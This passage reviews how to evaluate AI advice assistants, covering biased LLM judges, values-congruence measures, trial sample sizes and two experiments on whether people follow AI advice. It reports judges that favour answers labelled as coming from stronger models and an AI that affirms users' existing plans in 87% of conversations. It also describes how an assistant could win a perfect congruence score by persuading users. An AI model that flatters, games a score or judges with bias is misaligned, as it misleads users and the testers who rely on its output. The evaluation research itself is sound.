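Thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so testers usually have another language model score them. That model can be biased. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to grade, all written by the same model but labelled as the work of different ones. Every agent they tested gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from a more capable model. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

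A judge might similarly give higher scores to replies that match its own recommendation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried to prevent this by telling the judge to consider, before scoring a reply's logic, whether the same reasoning would earn the same score if it supported a different moral stance. A tester can check for this bias by giving the judge two replies of equal quality, one recommending A and one recommending B, each to an engineer whose values favour that job. If the judge regularly scores replies for one job higher, the tester shouldn't use it to compare replies for A with replies for B.

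Judges are more accurate on simple questions. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, trained a small model to detect harmful advice. It picked the correct level of harm out of five 70% of the time, while a version that only separated safe replies from harmful ones was right 96% of the time. A tester should therefore ask the judge which job a reply recommends and whether the reply says that C could be better, then have a program calculate the score. Asking whether the reply "respects the user's values" leaves the hardest part of the test to the judge.

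People should still check a sample of the model's classifications. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 classify conversations about a donation, and a research assistant independently classified 10% of them. The researchers dropped five of their questions because the two agreed too little (*kappa* below 0.60). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement.

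### Measuring whether people chose what they value

An assistant could pass every test above without helping anyone choose better, since users might misunderstand or ignore its advice. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to measure people's decisions. Witteman and colleagues recommend that trials of values clarification report the decision itself along with decisional conflict, values congruence and regret. Some trials also measure *informed choice*, which requires a person to understand the options, choose in line with their values and act on the choice.

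| Measure | What researchers record | When | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values congruence | Whether the choice fits the person's stated values | Once they have decided | The stated values may be uninformed or badly measured |
| Informed choice | Congruence, knowledge and whether they acted on the choice | Once they have acted | A low score may reflect poor knowledge more than a poor match |
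| Decisional conflict | How uncertain and uncomfortable they feel | Before they decide | People can feel sure of a choice that doesn't suit them |
| Regret | Whether they would make the same choice again | Ideally long afterwards | They rarely learn how the other option would have gone |

The Decisional Conflict Scale, the usual questionnaire for the third measure, includes questions on how clear people feel about their values. Witteman and colleagues warn against using these questions to measure congruence, because someone can feel clear and still choose the wrong option. They also advise waiting before measuring regret. In one trial they reviewed, a clarification exercise reduced regret only after a year.

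Researchers disagree about how to measure whether choices match people's values, and the method greatly affects the result. In *Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values*, Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2015) found 18 trials of decision aids that measured this. Eight used a standard measure of informed choice, seven used other methods, and three didn't explain their method clearly. In the 11 trials with usable figures, an average of 38% of people without a decision aid chose in line with their values, with a range of 12% to 67%, compared with an average of 50% of people with one. In the colon cancer experiments by Witteman's team, 78% of people without help chose in line with the values they had just stated. People probably don't differ that much in how well they choose. Many people whose choice fits their values fail a test that also requires knowledge, and medical decisions are usually harder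 to score than the simple one in the experiments.

#### Scoring a method with its own answers

Congruence can also be circular. Suppose an assistant asks the engineer to divide 100 points among his priorities, and he gives pay 30. It recommends B, he takes B, and the researchers count his choice as congruent because B ranks first when pay has a weight of 0.30. If they had asked him to choose between made-up jobs, his answers might have implied a weight of 0.45, which favours C. The trial can't detect this error because the advice and the score are both based on the same 30 points. An assistant that measured everyone's values badly but persuaded them all to follow its advice would get a perfect congruence score.

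Researchers can avoid this circularity by asking everyone the same questions about their values before anyone talks to the assistant. The questions should take a different form from the assistant's own and let people add values that aren't listed. The answers won't give the true weights either, but their errors affect both groups, so a difference between the groups is still informative.

Asking people about their values beforehand may help them clarify those values, which would make the assistant look less useful than it is. Witteman and colleagues also suggest that measuring congruence could bias decisions or make them worse. Researchers could check for these effects by asking only a random half of each group beforehand and comparing the two halves' choices.

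### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 20% of people without help choose against their values, and researchers want to know whether an assistant lowers this to 16%, about the same effect as explicit values clarification had in the trials that Witteman and colleagues pooled. They need

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.16. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.2944 ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,440 people in each group and 2,880 in all. If 5% drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 1,520 per group.

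Larger effects take far fewer people to detect. A fall from 20% to 12%, for example, takes only about 330 people per group. The number needed also depends on the starting rate. If 62% of people choose against their values without help, as the average in the trials Munro and colleagues reviewed suggests, detecting a fall of 4 points takes about 2,350 people per group. With 150 people per group, a trial could reliably detect only a fall from 20% to about 9% or lower, so finding no difference in a small trial does not show that an assistant is useless.

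### What people think of advice and what they do with it

Developers already have millions of ratings from users, but two recent experiments show why ratings aren't an adequate replacement for such trials.

In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, published in November 2026, people decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisors.

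People rated the AI's advice higher for quality than the human advice, at 3.7 on average compared with 2.6, and found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing. These gaps were all large, at about 0.9 to 1 standard deviation. The AI also affirmed what people were planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

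That doesn't prove the advice had no effect. The figures are compatible with the AI having reduced donations by as much as £10 or raised them by as much as £1, compared with no advice. The AI might also have helped generous people to give more and people short of money to give less, which would have fitted their values better without changing the average. The researchers didn't measure how well donations matched values, so the experiment can't rule this out. But a developer that saw only the ratings would have expected the AI's advice to make far more difference than the human advice, and the donations don't show that it did.

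Testers should also run the paired tests over several turns, because a model's answer to a single prompt may not match what it recommends in a conversation. When the researchers in the experiment asked the model directly how to split the £97, it gave the whole amount to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisors suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated the user's point of view.

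Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about their hobbies and received tips on them. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. People followed advice about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low.

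Immediately after the conversation, people who got advice on a personal problem felt slightly worse than a control group who talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up the difference had gone. Users who got advice based on their personal information followed it slightly more often than users who got advice without it (78%, compared with 74%). They also felt slightly better at the follow-up, but still no better than the control group.

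The control group shows why later satisfaction can mislead too. People who had followed the advice rated it about one point more helpful on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The gap was just as large for advice about hobbies, so it doesn't prove that the advice worked. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. Immediate ratings could instead understate how useful advice is, since an honest conversation about a failing marriage may leave someone feeling worse than a chat about gardening. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI trying to build a relationship with users improved their mood for a while but brought no lasting benefit to their wellbeing.

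The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether AI advice influences people. Most people in the UK trial said they had followed the advice, but in the other experiment donations hardly differed. This may be partly because the UK trial relied on people's own reports, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. An assistant that agrees with people will also often recommend what they already meant to do, so they can follow its advice without changing anything. People also don't accept all advice equally. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

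Wellbeing is also an imperfect measure of good advice. Someone who leaves a well-paid job to care for a parent may feel worse for months and still have chosen what matters most to them. Neither experiment compared people's choices with values measured beforehand, although a few extra questions at the start would have made this possible. Developers can still use ratings to identify replies that people found rude or confusing, but not to judge whether the advice suited them.
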